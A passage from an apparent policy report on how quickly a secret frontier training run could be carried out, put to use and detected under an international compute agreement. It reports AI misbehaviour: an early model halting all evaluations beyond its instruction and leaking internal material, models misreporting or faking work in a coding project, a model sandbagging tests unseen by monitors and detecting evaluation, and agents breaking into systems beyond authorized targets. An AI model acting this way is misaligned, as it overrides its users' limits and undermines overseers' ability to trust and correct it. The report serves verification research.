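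This estimate could be too low for a given cluster. If post-training grows to half of a $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP total, post-training would take 83 days on the same chips. Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, and generating text keeps the chips less busy than training on it. At 10 percent utilization, post-training would take 58 days instead of 16.5. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence. If each attempt takes an hour and the developer wants 500 successive rounds of improvement, the run takes at least 500 hours, or about three weeks, however many chips it uses.

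Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. The training itself can be very short, since someone else has already done the work of finding good answers. Collecting the output takes longer, but a party can spread that over months of seemingly ordinary use of the stronger model. The result is usually somewhat weaker than the model it learned from, so distillation is better suited to catching up with a rival than to overtaking everyone.

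The shorter routes are also harder to write rules for. Shavit excluded fine-tuning of existing models and other small-scale training from his monitoring scheme because people can often do it on a few consumer graphics cards, so enforcing a rule on it would mean policing personal computers. A run of $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP is well above that scale, but a small, specialized run may not be.

### Preparation

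Epoch AI found in November 2025 that companies can build gigawatt data centers in two years or less. The example needs much less power. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW), or about 150 MW with the servers and network around them. A site of that size should take less time to build, though a builder that has to disguise deliveries and avoid the usual contractors will lose some of the time saved. Teague and colleagues looked mainly at data centers on the seabed, where constant repairs would cause a severe delay. They consider mines, excavated caverns and ordinary-looking industrial buildings much easier.

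A violator can avoid construction by using existing facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a run that combines 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. One such site draws about 6 MW, and roughly 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW. A state could also generate its own power, for example with the kind of reactor used in naval vessels. Splitting a run between distant sites slows it down because the chips must exchange results over longer links with less bandwidth. If splitting the run required 30 percent more chip time, a figure the report uses as an illustration, the 165-day run would take 215 days. A violator might well accept another seven weeks of training to save a year or more of construction.

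Chips are probably harder to obtain than buildings, but some parties may already have them. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in breach of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 chip provides.) The central estimate is 660,000, more than six times the 100,000 in the example. These chips presumably went to many different buyers, so a government that wanted them for one secret run would first have to gather or connect them. But if they were already in the country before an agreement began, monitors would have no new purchases to notice. 100,000 of these chips also become a smaller share of the total each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

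A party that already runs a suitable cluster for permitted work has the least to prepare. It has the chips, power, cooling and staff, and it has already found most of the faulty parts. It still has to free up capacity, bring in the data and test the code at small scale, which could take anywhere from days to a few months, depending on how much of this it did earlier for lawful projects. Few organizations own such clusters, but not all of them are AI developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute.

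Experiments could be the largest hidden use of compute. Epoch AI concluded that final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research and development compute, after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts in order to go public. In theory, a company that follows others should need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked. MiniMax's figures fit that theory but Z.ai's do not, and Epoch AI considers the question open because it has data from only three companies. A violator with a lawful research program can run its experiments openly, but one that must hide them needs more time. If the experiments take as much compute as the final run and share its 100,000 chips, the secret work lasts eleven months.

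### How much better methods shorten the run

All these lengths assume a fixed amount of training compute, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as algorithmic efficiency grows.

The usual estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a model of a given capability about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that, at this rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Epoch AI also estimates a factor of three, with a range of two to six. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the yearly gain at 16 to 60 times for developers catching up to a level others have already reached.

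The table applies each rate for one year to the model that takes $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run on 100,000 H100s | Run on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 days | 4.5 years |
| 3 times | 55 days | 18 months |
| 6 times | 28 days | 9 months |
| 16 times | 10 days | 3.4 months |
| 60 times | 3 days | 4 weeks |

At the highest rate, a cluster that is harmless today could, by next year, reproduce a frontier model within a month. The evidence for that rate is thin. The post groups models of similar ability into bands and measures how training compute falls within each band. Some of the steepest falls start from xAI's Grok models, which used so much compute that almost any successor looks efficient beside them. The author therefore prefers the median of the bands, and notes that bands without Grok models also show fast progress. The estimate also leaves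 out closed models whose training compute isn't publicly known, which the author would usually expect to make it too low.

The estimates can differ this much partly because they measure different things. A developer that is catching up can improve without new discoveries by reading about methods that worked, hiring people who used them and training on text generated by stronger models. A developer at the frontier has no one to copy. The higher rates are therefore relevant to a violator that wants to match a rival's existing model, while three to six times a year is a better assumption for one that wants to go beyond what anyone has. If all the leading developers pause at the same level, the lower range is the better assumption for the first to break the pause.

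Under a fixed cap on training compute, a lawful run of the same size yields a more capable model each year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the parties would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to hold capability constant. Each cut would mean that smaller clusters could carry out a forbidden run, so monitors would have to watch those too.

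## How soon after training can the model be put to use?

A violator could start using a new model within about a day of having a usable checkpoint, and would not have to wait for training to end. Lawful developers take weeks or months to release a model, but they spend much of that time making it safe for outsiders to use, and they often use it themselves in the meantime.

### The steps from trained to usable

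After the first large training run, a developer finishes post-training, tests what the model can do and whether it is safe, connects it to the software that will run it, and finds chips for it. Many of these steps overlap with training.

Part of post-training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and a violator can skip that part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, mentions a "helpful only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. A violator could use a version like that. Skipping safety training would not necessarily save weeks at the end, however, because developers now spread it over the whole process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes safety measures that range from choosing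 data for the first run to grading answers during reinforcement learning.

Testing what a model can do takes days for a rough answer and weeks for a firm one. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It took another 25 days to confirm, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the critical level. By then, Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system in expert-led tests. A violator that wants the model for its own work can stop at the rough answer, or skip the benchmarks and try the model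 on that work.

Safety tests before internal use are short. Anthropic let its staff use checkpoints of earlier models as soon as evaluations during training suggested that they were ready. For Mythos Preview, it introduced a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use the model, and not in tools that let it act on its own. A team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including replaying a week of real requests from the company's programmers and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. A violator that skipped this review would save one day. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended, then restricts its use for an initial period before more staff can have it as a coding agent. OpenAI's system card does not give the length of this period. The company introduced stricter controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face,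 which hosts AI models, in July 2026.

Most of the software that runs the model exists before training ends, and a developer that uses reinforcement learning is already running the model at scale during training. A public service also needs safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use. Fable 5 has extra automated filters for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry, copying the model through distillation, and building rival models. Anthropic prioritized broad coverage over precision in these filters so that it could launch sooner, which suggests that they were holding up the release. A violator that trusts its users would not need these filters.

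A model can be used for research with only a rough setup. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, the effort took one week, and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called it a "chaotic sprint".

Finding chips to run the model takes almost no time, because the end of a training run frees the whole cluster for inference. Lawful developers have to divide their chips among customers, research and the next training run, and they may also use some for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. A violator that skipped this monitoring could run about a fifth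 more copies of its model on the same chips.

### How long developers have taken

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it about seven months later. The interval has since shrunk. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4.

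| Model | Start of interval | Release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | To the public, March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, February 24, 2026 | To selected partners, April 7, 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | In use on a large project by May 4, 2026 | To the public, June 9, 2026 | At least 36 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Results of internal use public by August 1, 2026 | To the first customers, September 3, 2026 | At least 33 days |

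The intervals for 2026 start at a date when the developer was already using the model, possibly well before training ended. Anthropic's staff were using early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still changing how it trained the model. METR, an outside organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, evaluated an early version in March and later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.

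Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 for a large software project before releasing the model. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The first commits date from May 4, and he merged the finished translation on May 14, almost four weeks before the public could use the model.

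OpenAI was getting results from Astra before it had worked out how dangerous the model was. On August 1, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote about ten advances in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI had made with an internal version of the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that nobody had made progress on any of the ten problems for at least a decade. The warning about Astra's hacking ability came six days after Willison's post.

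A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that extra safety work and the pause after the Hugging Face incident had delayed the release by some weeks. On September 3, the model went first to a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers were to get it "in the coming days".

### Why public release is the wrong finishing line

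A party that trains a model in secret has no reason to release it, since a release would reveal the violation. The relevant date is therefore the first day the model does something useful for its owner. In the cases from 2026, that day came at least a month before release.

Some models are put to use without being released. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The model belonged to an internal research track, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone* noted that OpenAI did not expect to release it soon. In October 2026, the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts from another unreleased model. Outsiders learned of both models because OpenAI announced the results, which a violator would not do.

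The same problem affects rules that take effect once a model shows dangerous abilities. In an essay for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) objects that the model already exists by then, so somebody could steal it.

The end of training is also too late a deadline for detection, because the violator can use checkpoints before then. Suppose the agreed cap is $10^{26}$ FLOP and a violator starts the 165-day run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. The run crosses the cap on day 33, with 132 days left, and every checkpoint from then on is a forbidden model.

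These early checkpoints are weaker than the final model, but perhaps not by much. If efficiency triples each year, halving the training compute reduces ability about as much as using methods from seven and a half months earlier. A checkpoint from the middle of the run would be somewhat weaker than this suggests, because developers usually shrink the weight updates toward the end of training, which improves the model. But a violator could copy the checkpoint and run this final stage on it separately, using part of the cluster.

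To use a checkpoint from the first large run early, the violator would still need to post-train it, which could occupy all 100,000 chips for the 16.5 days calculated earlier. The violator would have to interrupt the main run for that time or do less post-training. If the violation consists only of reinforcement learning on a permitted model, the violator can mostly avoid this problem, because each checkpoint can already follow instructions and use tools.

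### How many copies could run at once?

Each copy of a model can work on a separate task. To produce one token, a copy performs about two operations for each active parameter, which is another name for an active weight. With $N$ chips of speed $s$ and utilization $u$, a model with $P$ active parameters, and $r$ tokens per second for each copy, the number of copies is

$$\text{copies} = \frac{N \times s \times u}{2 \times P \times r}.$$

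Take the 100,000 H100s from the training example, now at 20 percent utilization, and a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second per copy:

$$\frac{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.2}{2 \times 10^{11} \times 50} = 2\times10^{6}.$$

The result is two million copies, or 20 per chip. This is an upper bound because it counts only arithmetic, and the chips are likely to run short of memory first. They must store the weights, plus intermediate results for all the text each copy is working with, and read both from memory for every new token.

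An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads from it at about 3.35 terabytes per second. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 100 GB, so they don't fit on one chip. A server with eight H100s can hold them and has 540 GB left. If each copy is in the middle of a long task and needs 10 GB for its intermediate results, there is room for 54 copies, compared with the 160 that the server's computing speed would allow. The server can read its memory fast enough for only 43 of them to write 50 tokens a second, so the whole cluster would run about 540,000 copies.

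Many large models also have far more parameters than they use for any one token, and all the parameters take up memory. If the model had a trillion parameters in total, it would need two servers, which together would have room for only 28 copies, and the cluster could run at most 175,000 copies. Shorter tasks need less memory, so the cluster could run more copies for those.

Even the lowest of these figures is far above the "thousands of copies" that Rodriguez imagines an AI company using for research, and a violator could do a lot with far fewer. Sumner ran about 64 copies at the peak of the Bun project. In the example with 43 copies per server, that would take two servers, or 16 of the 100,000 chips. Fable 5 may be much larger than the model in the example, but even a hundred times as many chips would be less than 2 percent of the cluster, and the violator could continue training on the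 rest.

Such a project also needs little computation. Willison (2026) reports that before the merge, the Bun translation used 690 million output tokens and 5.9 billion new input tokens, which would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. With the example model, the cluster could do the arithmetic for all these tokens in a little over a minute. The project took eleven days because most steps had to wait for earlier ones. The code had to exist before it could compile, and it had to compile before the tests could run. How soon a new model produces something useful therefore depends more on the task than on the number of chips.

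### What a violator loses by skipping the tests

An untested model can harm its owner. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations that anyone at Anthropic was running. Another early version posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. A leak like that would embarrass a lawful company, but it could expose a covert program. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions.

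The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behavior, partly because it is rare and tends to appear in long sessions that are hard to simulate. The company found it by monitoring real use. A violator that skipped only the review would therefore have lost little, but one that also skipped monitoring would have discovered the problems only once they caused damage.

Safety training also affects whether a model stays within its task. When OpenAI tested its models on difficult or impossible tasks, Astra never went beyond its authorized target, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when run without the public version's safeguards. A violator that skipped or shortened this kind of training to save time might get a model that attacks systems its owner never meant it to touch.

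More ordinary errors also cause delays. While monitoring a software release at Anthropic, Mythos 5 reported no sign of errors after checking for only one kind. Once staff knew that something was wrong, its investigation undercounted the errors by a factor of 20, according to Anthropic. In the Bun project, copies of the model disrupted one another's work, and some replaced code that did not compile with empty placeholders. Sumner could correct this because Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, which let him measure progress without trusting the model. An untested model is most useful for tasks where a program can check the result. Relying on it for intelligence analysis or military planning is riskier, because a mistake may stay hidden until someone has acted on it.

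Secrecy makes it harder to find such faults. Anthropic noticed that limiting access during the review was in tension with trying the model in as many settings as its staff would later use. A covert program has this problem for as long as it stays secret, because every additional user might reveal the program, and it can't give the model to outside testers. But secrecy limits the amount of work less than one might expect, since Sumner mostly supervised the 64 copies alone.

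Finally, a violator that skips evaluation does not know what its model can do. It might act on an advantage the model doesn't provide, or overlook an ability that would have mattered. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

A full evaluation would not remove all of this doubt. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing, at least when testers push it to. Rodriguez writes that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

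A careful violator might therefore spend several weeks testing the model before relying on it for anything important. Monitors should not count on that delay, because a party that cheats out of fear of falling behind has good reason to hurry.

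## How fast would use of the model give its owner an advantage?

A model that is good at hacking could benefit its owner within days. Faster AI research takes months to produce a large lead. Biological and chemical weapons need laboratory work as well as the model's advice, and most military and economic gains probably take even longer.

The available time, $A$, therefore depends on what the other parties fear. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning on a permitted model took 16.5 days on 100,000 H100s. The deadline could fall in the third or fourth week if the other parties fear a cyberattack, but they probably have several more months if they fear only that the violator will pull ahead in research.

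### Cyber operations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability with a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. The first version completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for an earlier Claude model, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

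An owner that can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. If attempts are independent, three tries at the higher rate have a 94 percent chance of at least one success. But a failed attempt may alert a real target. Quinn also notes in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's success against hardened software have since partly answered that question.

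To steal secrets with the model, the owner also needs a worthwhile target, a connection that doesn't lead back to the covert program, and people who can use the stolen information. A state's intelligence service already has all of these. The theft can do irreversible harm immediately, because repairing the victim's computers doesn't make the stolen information secret again.

Some cyber advantages would last longer than a single break-in. If a secret model found a way to break a common form of encryption, its owner could read other people's messages until they learned of the weakness and replaced the system. In December 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #197* that the American government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They were reacting to recent advances in cryptography whose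 details were still unclear.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but somebody still has to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the explanation helps. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters.

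Access to a model did not significantly increase completion of the core tasks, the trial's main outcome. Four of 77 participants with a model (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five of 76 without one (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with a model also tended to get further through the procedures.

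The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, so the null result is weak evidence about a model trained in 2026 or later. Learning lab work through practice would still take time. The trial also tested novices, so it can't show how much a model would help the trained scientists that a state breaking an agreement would use.

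The model's owner would need a laboratory, materials and skilled staff, and would probably need months to acquire them if it did not already have them. Chemical weapons have similar physical requirements, though the trial did not cover chemistry. Deleting the model would not remove a weapon that had already been made.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A violator can also use its model to build a better one. This advantage accumulates gradually. If the model doubles the speed of its owner's research, then after six months the owner is six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

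The most direct evidence on the speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's main index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and that the true overall speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, six months of work would yield two to twelve extra months of progress.

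The report is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better by comparison.

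Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, and the company wrote that it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report as showing that they had. The disagreement is partly about timing, since METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Neither reading is secure, because the best estimate is so close to the threshold and the range extends well below it.

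Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. This share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Staff opinions are even less informative. In informal polls, employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI, which METR called very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions.

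In the spring, it was still reasonable to doubt that AI progress had accelerated. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. The three stronger models that METR saw make this explanation less likely. A violator would still need good researchers, because METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

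### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

If each model speeds up work on the next, progress might keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. Their condition is

$$r \times p \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$, the return to research, is the percentage gain in training efficiency for each 1 percent increase in research effort. It is set at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each point on the index raises effective research effort by a fraction $p$. The term $c$ is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and its value is about 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if $p$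 exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

The paper then compares this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, and the company's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over roughly that period. That is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the gain per point is probably increasing. The conclusion could change quickly. In the later polls, employees reported twice the benefit from the newest model that they had reported from Mythos 5. If the polls are accurate and the newest model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, the gain per point would exceed the threshold.

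This is consistent with METR's finding, because Anthropic adds chips and people every year, while the condition assumes that both stay fixed. A violator with a hidden cluster is closer to the fixed case, because buying more chips or hiring more researchers increases the risk of exposure. It also has to divide its chips between running its AI researchers and testing their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to be brief. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

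Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks a sustained acceleration is more likely than not. Christiano and Wiblin published a version of Christiano's November 2026 lectures, and Wiblin's introduction summarizes Christiano's view that much faster gains are likely within a year or two. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano's estimate had risen from 50 percent to about two thirds in two months, based on data he had little confidence in.

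He argued partly by analogy with mathematics, where he said AI had made more progress in October than people had in the previous decade. Machine learning could follow, though he conceded in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that it is messier and depends more on compute. This difference is important for a covert program because testing a new training method may require a run large enough to attract attention, while checking a proof often takes little compute.

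### Military and economic gains

Some military uses, such as hacking and analyzing intelligence, could begin as soon as the model works. New weapons take longer because the owner must still build and test them and train people to use them, so it might have an excellent design long before it has the weapon. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and later in messier ones.

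Economic gains also lag behind ability. Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, on which the share of jobs AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2 percent to around 40 percent in a year. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The owner of a secret model also cannot advertise it to customers. It could sell the model's work as its own, but the more it sold, the more people would wonder how it had produced the work.

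### How large a lead does one run buy?

The same index allows a rough estimate of the advantage. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If training compute has the same effect on the index as efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a run with $k$ times the permitted compute gains about $6.5 \times \ln k$ points. The table compares this gain with normal progress at the frontier and with the progress of rivals who stay under the cap while their methods become three times as efficient each year.

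| Compute relative to the cap | Gain on the index | Normal frontier progress | Time for capped rivals to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 points | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 10.5 points | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 15 points | 13 months | 25 months |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by roughly four months. A run at twice the cap would therefore give its owner about the same lead that top closed developers already have. That lead is commercially valuable, but it has not so far let its holders dominate everyone else. A run at five times the cap would give a lead more than twice as long.

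These figures are based on the assumptions that the violator and its rivals start at the cap with equally good methods, and that a one-point gain on the index is equally useful anywhere on the scale. But a small gain could matter a great deal if it lets a model do something new, such as break into well-defended systems without help.

### Why a lead lasts longer when the others have stopped

In an open race, rivals would make up the 10.5 points in about nine months. Under a cap they would need twice as long, because they could improve only their methods. They may need even longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods have improved only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. If capped rivals progress at the slower rate, they would take four years to close the fivefold gap.

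If the others have stopped research as well as training, the gap doesn't close until they resume. If they have the same chips and methods as the violator and respond to the discovery by starting the same 165-day run, they will finish later than the violator by the time they took to discover the violation and respond, $D + R$. Discovery after five months and a response time of two months would give the violator a seven-month lead. The lead would be longer if the others had reassigned their staff and chips during the pause, and shorter if they could use a larger cluster.

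Secrecy also slows competitors, because they can't copy a model they don't know about. The model's owner can still learn from everyone else's lawful work.

### Can a lead of months become permanent?

The argument that a lead could become permanent starts from the feedback loop. If two developers have equal resources, one is three months behind the other on the same path, and both double their training efficiency every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as efficient. If progress accelerates until efficiency doubles every six weeks, the same three months make the leader four times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power between companies or states.

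In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (August 2026), the host and guest debate whether AI could go from human level to tens of billions of far more capable systems within about a year. The host has long doubted it because he expects compute and data from human experts to run short. If he is right, the leader will slow down and the others will have time to catch up.

Even a rapidly growing lead is not permanent by itself. The pursuers still have their chips and can keep improving, and some of them have nuclear weapons. To make the lead permanent, the owner would have to use it to stop them, for example by disabling their data centers or forcing them to give up their programs. The cyber results make disabling data centers more plausible than it was a few years ago, but it is unknown whether this would work against several prepared states at once.

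The violator might also lose control of its own model. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano saw a real chance that AI systems would exist within six to 18 months that humanity would find very hard to defeat if they fought back, though he has said that any such estimate is a subjective opinion. If the violator did lose control of such a system, the damage would be permanent for everyone, including the violator, and detection would have to come before people lost the ability to shut the system down.

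The answer also affects who will agree to monitoring. War on the Rocks argues that mutual warning appeals to both sides only while neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead is decisive, the side ahead has no reason to accept inspections that would weaken its advantage.

Once the owner's lead is permanent, discovering the training run can no longer change the outcome. Verifiers cannot handle uncertainty about when that will happen by planning around the average. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that the lead becomes permanent after six months, and otherwise expect to have five years. The average is about four and a half years, but a monitoring system designed around that figure would be four years too late in the six-month case, the only one in which being late cannot be remedied.

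## How quickly could monitoring find the run?

Inspectors could in principle find a training run on declared chips within two weeks of its crossing an agreed cap, if it were as large as the biggest run on public record, but the logging technology they would need is not ready. If the chips are undeclared, the delay depends mostly on the size of the site. Monitors may notice a site with 100,000 chips during construction, but they could miss one with 5,000 for as long as it runs.

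The table lists the main ways monitors could learn of a violation. The lags are rough estimates based on how each method works, because published proposals mostly cover whether a method would detect a violation and seldom how soon.

| Channel | First stage it can reveal | Likely lag | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Purchase of chips | Weeks to months after chips go missing, often before training | Chips sold before the register began |
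| On-chip logs with sampled inspections | Training | Days to weeks after a large run crosses the alarm threshold | Undeclared and exempt chips |
| Site inspections | Installation of chips | On average, a third to a half of the time between scheduled visits | Unknown sites, and runs that fit between visits |
| Satellite and power data | Construction | Months, often before training | Small or disguised sites |
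| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Planning | Days to years | Small, loyal teams |
| Evaluators inside companies | Planning | Days to weeks | Work at other sites |
| Legal duties to notify | Planning | Up to two weeks in the EU | Anyone willing to lie |

### Following the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that monitors would start with hardware because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

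Few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an Existential Risk Observatory review of enforcement proposals, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Shavit would use this bottleneck to build a directory of chip owners. Monitors would track each chip from the factory to its final owner, and whoever last held a missing chip would be held responsible for it.

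A register can give warning before training starts, because a violator has to divert chips before it can use them. How soon the warning comes depends on how often inspectors check that the chips are where the register lists them. Suppose an owner has 100,000 registered chips and secretly moves 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 63 randomly chosen chips a month, they have a 47 percent chance of asking for a missing one in the first month and a 98 percent chance within six months. If the owner moves 10,000, inspectors will almost certainly notice in the first month.

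Chips that buyers already own when an agreement begins are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but its catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the total. In a proposal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips with the help of manufacturers' customer records.

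Even the remaining 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips, about 300,000, could be enough for a violation. That is three times as many as in the running example. If one party could gather them all, and each did the work of an H100, they would finish the 165-day run in 55 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert project, before accounting for the chance of detection. That figure presumably refers to a later year with many more chips in the world.

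If the register stops new chips from going missing, a violator's secret stock can't grow, so monitors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Better training methods will still let the violator do more with the chips it has.

### What the chips record

Under Shavit's scheme, declared chips keep a record that inspectors can read later. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the software that controls it) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact weights produce, and saves the hash where the owner cannot change it. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each copy.

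The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including its settings, its data in order, and checkpoints. At first, the inspectors receive only hashes of this transcript, so they learn no trade secrets. They choose chips at random and examine them at the data center or a neutral site, checking serial numbers, reading the stored fingerprints and looking for signs of tampering.

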